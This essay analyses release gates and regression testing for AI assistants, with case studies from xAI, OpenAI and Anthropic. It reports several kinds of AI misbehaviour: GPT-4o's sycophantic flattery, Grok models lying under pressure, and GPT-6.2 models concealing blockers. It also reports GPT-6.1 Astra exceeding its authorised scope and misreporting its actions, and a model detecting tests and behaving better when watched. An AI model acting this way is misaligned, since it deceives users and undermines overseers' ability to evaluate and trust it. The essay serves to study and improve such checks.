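Line coverage is not very informative for a support assistant, because almost every conversation runs the same program code. Conversations differ in what the customer asks and what the model does. An evaluation of the whole assistant is also more like a system test, which runs a large part of an application at once, than a unit test, which runs one small function. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, a software vendor's own study, found that coverage was a meaningful guide for unit tests but much less reliable for system tests. In the worst case, a system test suite had only a 28.5% chance of discovering a bug in the code it ran.

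A team could instead count the customer intents that its tasks cover, such as cancelling an order or disputing a charge. It could also count the written rules that the assistant must follow, or the tools it can use. Bhardwaj proposes five measures for agents in AgentAssay, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tools | Share of the available tools that the agent used during the tests |
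| Paths | Different sequences of actions and tool calls, as a share of the estimated total |
| States | Different situations the agent reached, on a scale that levels off as more appear |
| Boundaries | Share of extreme tool inputs tested, such as an empty list or the largest allowed amount |
| Models | Share of the supported language models that the team tested |

If the tests use three of an agent's ten tools, tool coverage is 30%, and regressions in the other seven may go unnoticed. Tool coverage is useful to know, but like line coverage, it counts anything that runs, even if no test checks the result. For example, a conversation in which the assistant issues a refund covers the refund tool even if the only grader scores politeness.

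The number of possible paths is unknown, so Bhardwaj estimates it with a formula ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If the tests reveal d different paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). If many paths appear only once, many others probably remain unseen. For example, with 40 paths, 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate is 52 and coverage is 40/52, or 77%. If one more trial reveals a new path, the estimate rises to about 55 and coverage falls to 74%, even though the team has tested more. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall in this way when the number of tests is limited.

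State coverage is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states the tests reached and λ is the number the team expected. A suite that reaches 50 states scores 63% if the team expected 50 and 86% if it expected 25. The team also decides what counts as a distinct state, so two teams could report very different coverage for the same conversations.

Bhardwaj combines the five measures with a geometric mean, so the combined score is zero if any measure is zero. In the proposed gate, a version that passes its tests but has too little coverage goes to a person for review instead of being blocked. This is sensible because low coverage is a lack of evidence, not evidence of a fault. Bhardwaj states that suites with higher coverage should find more faults, but the published experiments included no planted faults and so could not test this.

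AgentAssay's mutation testing measures more directly whether a suite would detect damage. It alters one part of an agent at a time, and can drop an instruction from the prompt, remove a tool or make its description misleading, switch to an older model, or cut off part of the text the model receives. The insurer's shortened instruction file is a natural example of a dropped instruction, and without the fifth check the suite would not have detected it.

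Because an agent's answers vary even without a mutation, a mutant counts as detected only if the suite's verdict changes or there is a statistically significant difference in the pass rate or other behaviour, such as which tools the agent uses. The mutation score therefore rises when the suite detects any change in behaviour, even a harmless one, a problem that ordinary programs mostly avoid. For example, replacing "summarize" with "condense" in a prompt produces a mutant, but Bhardwaj says that a well-designed agent should be robust to such a change. A release gate instead needs separate counts of the harmful alterations it blocks and the harmless ones it lets through.

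The score also depends on which mutants the team leaves out. Bhardwaj excludes mutants that show no significant difference from the original in repeated trials, presuming that they behave identically. Some of these may be real faults that the trials were too few to reveal, and leaving them out inflates the score. Inozemtseva and Holmes had a similar problem because they excluded every mutant that the full set of tests missed, up to 35% of the total.

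Mutation testing is also expensive. Testing 20 mutants on 50 tasks with 30 trials each would take 30,000 runs, or $4,500 at 15 cents a run. Bhardwaj estimates that using 30% of the kinds of alteration and stopping clear cases early could save 85%. An occasional check of the suite would then be affordable, but repeating it for every change would still be expensive.

The other ways of counting have no natural total either. A suite might include 11 of 12 broad customer intents (92%) but only 30 of the 60 narrower intents that the same conversations could be divided into (50%). Written rules are easy to count, but "never ask for a password" applies to a narrow situation and "be honest" applies to nearly every answer. One task per rule gives 100% coverage but barely tests the second rule. The number of paths isn't fixed either, because agents regularly take valid approaches that a test's designers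 did not anticipate, according to Anthropic.

Slices can't provide the total because teams form them from tasks they already have. If no task concerns gift cards, the slices won't show that gift cards are missing. Muse and colleagues also describe automatic slicing as an open research problem, since the tasks in each group should be related in meaning and the system should perform consistently on them.

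A team could instead take a random sample of 500 customer requests from last month and have someone mark which ones resemble a task in the suite. If 410 do, coverage is 82%, in that person's judgement and for that month's requests. Rare but serious requests would barely affect the figure, so the team would still need a separate list of those. The 90 unmatched requests are probably more useful than the percentage, because each could become a new task.

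## Release logs, published thresholds and practitioner surveys

Companies rarely publish the results of their release gates, but Maiorano's paper on the marketing assistant's five-part gate lists the results of all 38 runs of the suite, over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The assistant was promoted 36 times, rejected twice and never held for review, the middle outcome.

### Thirty-eight runs of one gate

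Four of the five measures met their thresholds in every run:

| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research tasks that keep their context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrive | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers that cite sources where needed | At least 80% | 50–100% |

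Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed sources cited any. The gate rejects outright below 56%. In the third run the share rose to 100%, and it stayed at or above 86% in later runs. Maiorano does not say whether the team had repaired the assistant or changed how the gate recognises a citation.

Two of the other measures could not have helped anyone choose between releases. Context preservation was 100% throughout because ordinary code supplies the context, so a lower score would mean this code had broken. The safety score depended only on which suite the team ran, at 97% in all nine runs of 59 tests and 96% in all eight runs of 106, regardless of changes to the assistant between runs.

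Maiorano estimated the value of each measure by removing it and recalculating the decisions. Without the citation measure, the gate would have promoted both rejected versions, which Maiorano counts as two missed "severe failures". But the only severe failures in the log are the two low citation scores, so this result was certain in advance. The result does show that a gate based only on task success and speed would have let both versions through.

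The 80% threshold for task success was lenient. In trials before the study, the assistant usually succeeded on 92 to 95% of tasks, and Maiorano set the threshold lower to avoid needless rejections as the suite grew. If the true success rate had fallen from 95% to 85%, tripling the failures, the assistant would still have passed a 106-test run more than 90% of the time. Maiorano justifies the citation threshold partly by pointing to the two rejections, so those rejections are weak evidence that the threshold was well chosen.

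The paper also reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in a later run. Promotions and rollbacks both depended on the same gate, and the assistant had not yet launched to outside customers. A gate that approved everything after the second run would have produced the same record. Complaints from staff who used the assistant would have been more independent evidence.

### Whether a falling pass rate rules out overfitting

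The task success rate fell as the suite grew from 59 to 133 tests. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise, was −0.32, and chance alone would produce a trend that strong about 0.4% of the time. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder tests and argues that it counts against overfitting, because the success rate should have stayed level or risen if the team had written tests that the assistant was sure to pass.

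That argument deals with easy tests, but a team can also overfit by tuning the assistant to the tests it already has. The assistant would then do well on the old tests and worse on each new batch, so the overall score would fall whenever the suite grew. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of failures in each run of the main suites:

| Tests in the suite | Failed tests in each run, in order |
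|---|---|
| 59 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 86 | 5, 4, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 |
| 88 | 4, 5, 1, 0 |
| 106 | 7, 3, 9, 4, 4, 2, 0, 1 |
| 133 | 6, 2 |

Failures jump when the team adds tests, then decline while the suite stays the same. While the suite had 106 tests, the first four runs had 23 failures and the last four had 7, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the smaller changes probably are due to chance, since failures rose from one to four when the team added only two tests.

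Tuning to the tests would produce this pattern, but so would repairing faults that the new tests exposed. Maiorano acknowledges that it would take controlled experiments on a fixed set to tell whether the tests had become harder or the assistant had become worse. To distinguish repairs from tuning, the team would also need questions that its developers had never seen.

The pass rate may not mainly measure answer quality. Maiorano examined 20 failed tests, and 16 had failed only because the response took too long. If that is typical, the falling pass rate is weak evidence for or against overfitting.

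Responses got slower over the four weeks (tau 0.37). Maiorano attributes this to the larger and harder suite, but the tests ran one after another, so extra tests alone should not slow each answer. In three late runs of 83 tests, the time within which 95% of responses arrived was 14.2 to 14.6 seconds. In the earlier runs of 86 tests, the median was 11.4 seconds. Either the later questions took more work or the assistant had slowed down and was close to failing the gate.

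### Checking the gate against other judges

Maiorano compared the gate with other judges, using the answers from those 20 failed tests and from 40 that passed. Two people and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judge model's ratings matched the gate's verdicts on 63% of answers, a Cohen's kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

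Maiorano attributes the low figure to the two measuring different things. The judge model read only the text, so it accepted 9 of the 16 slow answers. It also accepted all four answers that had failed for other technical reasons, such as going through the wrong part of the system. These 13 answers account for 13 of the 22 disagreements.

The other nine are more worrying because the gate had passed answers in which the judge model found problems such as text that broke off, invented product features, stock replies to specific questions and the wrong language. Maiorano presents this as a sign that the two methods complement each other. They may, but customers would still have received bad answers, and invented features are among the errors the gate was meant to catch.

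The two people also disagreed with the gate. The published agreement figures imply these acceptance rates:

| Judge | Accepted, of 40 answers the gate passed | Accepted, of 20 answers the gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 34 | 14 |
| Second person | 36 | 18 |
| Judge model | 31 | 13 |

The second person accepted 90% of the answers in both groups, so the gate's result did not predict that person's judgment. Depending on the judge, between 10% and 23% of the answers that passed the gate were unacceptable. If the sample is typical, the share of acceptable answers was between 77% and 90%, compared with an average success rate of 98% in the log. The lower figure is below the gate's own 80% threshold. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and Maiorano balanced it across question types.

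### How far a production suite can be cut

Half of Maiorano's runs took less than seven minutes, and each extra test added about six seconds. Suites for larger agents can take much longer, so teams may be tempted to run only part of them. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent at Meta that both researchers worked on. The agent has tens of thousands of monthly users, and one run of its main 519-question benchmark takes about three hours.

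The study used records of 574 runs over 52 days. It used the first half to design shorter versions of the benchmark and the second half to check how closely each matched the full score. The simplest version was a random sample of questions. The others were a fixed set ranging from easy to hard and an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the results so far.

| Method | Average error with 100 questions | Average error with 200 questions |
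|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Fixed set across difficulty levels | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive test | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

The adaptive test was the most accurate, but the team deployed the fixed sets. The questions in a fixed set can all run at the same time, and developers can compare two versions question by question because both answered the same ones. The fixed sets also transferred well to five other agents, where 200 questions gave an average error of 1.5 points with no adjustment.

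She and Lin state that they did not measure how well the shorter tests detect regressions or reproduce a gate's decisions, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the latter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 1.4 points means a standard deviation of about 1.75. A version that scored one point above the threshold on the full benchmark would then fail on the fixed set of 200 about 28% of the time.

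Comparing two versions has a similar problem. The fixed set ranked the runs in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a Kendall correlation of 0.86, but ignoring ties, about 7% of pairs were in the wrong order. Most of those pairs probably had similar scores, and a gate that compares each small change with the previous version mostly compares versions with similar scores. A fixed set of 200 also leaves 319 questions unused, so it can't detect a regression confined to them. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark occasionally, which would find such a regression, though perhaps after its release.

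They also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed. This was less accurate than running a random sample of similar size. When 69% of the questions were still run, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a random 67%. The method is also a poor fit for a gate, because if an edit breaks something that has always worked, the reused result will still show a pass.

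### xAI's threshold for honesty

Some AI developers also set numerical conditions for releasing a whole model. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a Grok model could be deployed only if it lied on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of honesty. MASK first puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, then separately tests what it believes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) counts an answer as a lie if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

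xAI gave no reason for choosing one in two. Grok 4, whose model card has the same date as the framework, scored 43%, so the current model met the condition with seven points to spare. That does not prove that xAI chose the threshold to fit the model, but a limit slightly looser than the current score stops only a model that is clearly worse. For restricted questions about biology and chemistry, the same framework required models to answer fewer than one in 20.

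xAI's model cards and two outside sources give these rates:

| Model | Rate of lying | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Original |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Original |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Original |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified |
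| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | Regraded |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | Regraded |

xAI released at least one model that exceeded the threshold. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the figure for Grok Code Fast 1 and reports that xAI released the model anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, describes a model for writing software. Lying under pressure may matter less in a coding tool, but the condition did not exempt coding tools. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, gives both figures for Grok 4 Fast and recommends turning reasoning on to reduce lying.

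The LessWrong post also objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". xAI justifies the test on the grounds that a tendency to deceive may make people more likely to lose control of an AI system. Even if that is right, it does not explain why the cutoff should be 50%.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the condition unchanged in December, a month after Grok 4.1 had met it by one point. MASK has 1,000 questions, so the 95% interval around a score of 49% runs from about 46% to 52%. That is weak evidence that the true rate was below half. xAI had set no limit for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistakes. On that measure the rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without.

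The MASK test changed after Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on "a modified version" of the test and compares it with 43% for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure on the original test is also 43%, so the two rates may not be comparable. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* no longer counts answers as lies when the model is obviously playing a role, and it reports a rate of 0.67%. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses the same grading and reports nearly three times that rate.

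There is a good argument for the new grading, since xAI defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker means others to believe, and an actor reading a script does not meet that definition. But a company that regrades its own test should also report an old model's score under the new grading. Without a regraded score for Grok 4.1 or 4.20, nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the fall from 27% to under 1% came from more honest models. The old limit would also mean very little under the new grading, because a model could lie 25 times as often as Grok 4.6 and still pass.

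xAI no longer seems to apply the limit. The Grok 4.5 card calls the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", so a blocking test has become an advisory one. The section on loss of control in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June, names neither MASK nor a maximum rate. The final decision to release a model now rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This lets xAI take account of a flawed test, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a release broke the rules.

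### How many teams rely on people instead

Maiorano's team and the one at Meta may be unusual in testing so systematically. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build AI agents, between April and November 2025. Of 306 survey responses, 86 described agents in production or on trial with real users. People did most of the evaluation for 74% of these agents, supported by judge models and other automated methods. Three-quarters of teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

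Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of suitable benchmarks and the difficulty of building new ones. How people use these agents probably matters too. About 93% of the agents served people rather than other software, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. When an employee checks every answer, a bad release does less harm than in a system that acts alone, so the team needs a gate less.

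The survey does not give a reliable figure for the whole industry. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through a conference and an online course at Berkeley, a meetup on agents, and social media. They found interviewees through their own contacts and then referrals, and most of the teams were in the Americas. People who attend events about agents probably know more about evaluation than most, so reliance on human checks could be even higher elsewhere.

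Every question was optional, and the published counts for other questions range from 53 to 69 answers. With 60 answers, the margin of error on 74% would be about 11 points, before allowing for how the sample was recruited. Pan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Most of the researchers work at universities, and the others work at IBM, which sells AI software, and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. A finding that most teams do without formal benchmarks does not obviously help either company. The answers are at least a year old, so practice may have changed since.

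These percentages do not measure how many teams let a failed evaluation block a release. A team that relies mainly on human review may still have an automatic check that blocks releases for a few serious errors, and a team with a large benchmark may read the score without using it to block releases.

Some of the interviewed teams kept old models running beside new ones because their prompts, surrounding code and evaluations depended on how the old model behaved. If such a team gates releases on its existing suite, a better model may fail simply because it works differently, as Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench's standard scaffold.

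## Incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic check their releases far more thoroughly than most of the teams in that survey, but both have released changes that made their products worse. Their published accounts of these failures describe the checks they ran beforehand and the results. Sometimes the company had no test for the damage. In other cases, a relevant test was too insensitive to detect the damage, or a test detected it and the company accepted it in exchange for some benefit. Adding tests would help where none existed, but not where the company knowingly accepted the damage.

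### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering reached users in April 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For such updates, it often tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April adjustments concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback adjustment used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which made the model more likely to write answers that users rate highly.

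The combined model then went through several checks. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block the release, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff did what they call "vibe checks", spending a lot of time talking to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

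The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' impressions and released the update.

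The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

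OpenAI had no sycophancy test, and its A/B test was misleading. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it looks at in A/B tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether its answers have become more useful or only more agreeable. A test with ten times as many users would have measured the same preference more precisely, making the wrong decision look safer.

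Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately can't reveal harm that appears only when the changes are combined, and testing the combined model reveals it only if the suite measures that kind of harm.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. xAI later did the reverse by making its honesty test advisory. OpenAI said it would block a launch based on indirect measures or testers' impressions when no good measurement existed, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates.

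Blocking releases on testers' impressions would have stopped this update, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to four in five harmful updates and half of the harmless ones, only about 15% of the updates they object to would be harmful. A company that rejected every update its testers objected to would soon stop listening to them. It would make more sense to delay the release for a few days and turn the vague impression into a test, for example by showing the model a series of bad plans and counting how often it praises them.

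### Anthropic's server faults

The GPT-4o update changed the model itself, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline in Claude's answers in August and September 2025 entirely to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

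That third bug was in the step that finds the most probable candidates for the next word. Anthropic used a fast approximate method, which sometimes gave wrong results on one type of chip. The errors depended on irrelevant details, such as which operations ran just before or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. When engineers isolated the faulty code and ran it on ordinary processors, it gave the right answer.

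Before releasing a change, Anthropic usually ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on a small group of users first. The evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a stray character into a program may see the error message and fix the line. A grader that checks only the finished program would pass that trial, even though the user waited longer. A grader that also counted errors and corrections would be more likely to detect this kind of fault.

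The faults also affected few requests for much of that time. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's announcement that one bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with more impact from August 29. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports a peak of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, in one hour on August 31. A fault that ruins the answers to 1% of requests would lower a 92% pass rate to just over 91%. The shop's 200-task suite would have little chance of detecting that drop.

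Users noticed the problem first, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its privacy and security rules restrict engineers' access, which made the reports harder to investigate. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident page for the problem, the company had found the causes and deployed a mitigation for each by September 12. For the word-selection bug, it switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

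A stricter gate on model or prompt changes would have done little here, because the result depended on which server handled a request. A team can look for such faults by running its suite repeatedly on the live service and grouping the results by server. If one server in 20 has a fault that cuts its pass rate from 92% to 72%, the overall rate over 2,000 trials falls by one point, which is less than two standard deviations and could easily be luck. But the 100 or so trials on the faulty server show a drop of 20 points, which is more than seven standard deviations.

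### Three changes to Claude Code

In January 2026, Anthropic published the guide to evaluations that recommends running regression suites continuously. Between March and April it released three changes that made Claude Code, its coding agent, worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the history of each:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result of the checks |
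|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Slightly worse performance, much faster |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster resumption | No problem found |
| Word limits on Claude's messages | April 16 to April 20 | Less verbose answers | No regression in several weeks of testing |

The effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. On the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It also made users' usage limits last longer. Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message in the product.

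Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. After more complaints, it made high effort the default again. Anthropic now calls the original decision "the wrong tradeoff".

Adding tasks to the suite would not have prevented this mistake, because the suite had already measured a loss but could not measure how much users would mind it. Some users may have been right to prefer speed, and an average over many tasks is a poor guide to the experience of someone who uses the tool mainly for the hardest ones. Anthropic could have offered both settings to a random sample of users and watched which one they kept, although the GPT-4o update shows that short-term preferences can also mislead.

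The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of Claude's reasoning so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits. Because resuming a long session is expensive, Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But the program kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude continued to work but lost track of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The bug probably also made users reach their usage limits faster, since the program could no longer reuse stored text.

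The faulty code got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an evaluation that starts every trial in a new session would not trigger the fault. To catch it, a test would have to resume an old session, or set the program's clock forward, and then continue for several turns.

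Anthropic's staff were also using a slightly different product from the one customers used. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displays Claude's thinking hid it in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more code. Opus 4.7's result is encouraging, but it concerns one bug that the company already knew about. It doesn't show how often the reviewer would flag harmless code, which would determine whether it could block a release.

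When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be verbose, it added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression. When users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limits.

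Anthropic does not say how many evaluations were in the broader set. With enough of them, at least one would probably show a drop by chance. But with 20 evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance that at least one would give a false alarm for both models is only about 5%, assuming the two models' results are independent. The agreement between the models therefore makes a real effect more likely.

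Weeks of testing did not help because the suite was insensitive to this change. If the 3% means three percentage points, detecting a fall from 92% to 89% with the usual error rates takes nearly 1,200 tasks per version when the versions run on separate tasks. Choosing the right tasks may matter more than having many of them. A limit of 25 words between steps probably does most damage on long problems where Claude has to write out its plan as it works, and a suite of short tasks would barely detect that damage. Anthropic adds that the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, much as OpenAI's training adjustments had in combination with each other.

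The three changes affected different users at different times, so from outside they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that the many complaints had a real basis and that the faults were in the program around the models, not in the models. A gate that tested only the models would therefore have missed all three.

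Anthropic responded to each weakness separately. More of its staff now have to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad evaluation suite for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else will get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. Gradual rollout is the most useful of these measures against faults nobody anticipated, because it limits how many users a bad change reaches before someone complains.

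### Regressions that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 knowing that they were worse than GPT-6 Astra in one respect. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

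OpenAI reduced the problem substantially by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Those instructions don't carry over to other agents, so a company that builds its own agent on the models needs to write and test similar ones. The omissions can also distort that company's evaluations. If an agent can't open one of five sales files and reports a total without mentioning the missing file, a judge model that reads only the report may pass it.

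The same release included a regression that OpenAI tried to fix before launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI found the models had become easier to manipulate into answering high-risk requests, and then adjusted which of those requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this fixed only part of the problem.

Mowshowitz also doubts that similar alignment scores mean similar behaviour, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A newer model that detects more tests, and behaves better in them, could match the old score while behaving worse in real use, and the scores alone wouldn't show it. The same doubt applies to any gate that compares a new model with an older one, since the two may not be equally able to detect tests.

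OpenAI released GPT-5.6, disclosing in its system card that the model went beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. But in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over similar behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, announced the decision. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

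These decisions may be consistent. GPT-6.1's regressions may have been larger, and it had both problems at once. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes that combination as potentially dangerous. To check whether the decisions were consistent, an outsider would need all the models' scores on the same tests and the limits OpenAI set beforehand. Jackson approves of the cancellation but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone.

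To avoid gradual deterioration after a disclosed regression, OpenAI would need to compare its next model's omissions with those of GPT-6 Astra as well as GPT-6.2.

### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Companies publish incident reports after harmful changes reach users, but rarely report the ones they blocked. Suppose one company makes 100 harmful changes and its gate blocks 90, while another makes 20 and its gate blocks 10. Both release 10 harmful changes. If each publishes an explanation of three, outsiders see the same record, even though one gate catches 90% of harmful changes and the other 50%.

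The cancelled GPT-6.1 release is an exception, but it may have become public only because it was so prominent. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and confirmed the cancellation after The Wall Street Journal revealed it. Nobody outside the company would hear about a prompt edit that failed a suite. False blocks are even less visible, since outsiders have no reason to ask about a harmless change that never ships.

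Some of what these cases have in common is due to how they came to light. Every change passed the blocking checks, because a change that failed them would not have become an incident. Users' complaints were important in every case, but when staff notice a fault before customers do, they can usually fix it without publishing anything. The reports therefore don't show that users are generally better than evaluation suites at finding regressions.

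Like user feedback in general, these incident reports also over-represent faults that people can recognise, such as flattery or an agent that forgets what it was doing. People might never notice a slight rise in wrong tax advice.

OpenAI's account includes one total for calculating a failure rate, the five major updates to GPT-4o. If the withdrawn update was one of them, OpenAI reversed one in five. With so few updates, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 4% to 62%. Even a precise rate would cover only released updates, not the versions that OpenAI's checks had rejected.

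The companies also wrote these accounts themselves and had reputations to protect, so their admissions are more credible than their reassurances. Neither company had much to gain from its admission: OpenAI revealed that it released the update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic revealed that it had measured a loss and accepted it. Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it from the postmortem.

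Outsiders could estimate how well a gate works only if a company published how many changes the gate blocked, how many of those proved harmful on investigation, and how many harmful changes the company later found among those that passed. The last count would still omit harmful changes that nobody noticed. The company can estimate how many there are by planting faults of realistic size in some candidate versions without telling the people who run the gate, counting how many of those versions pass, and then withdrawing them.
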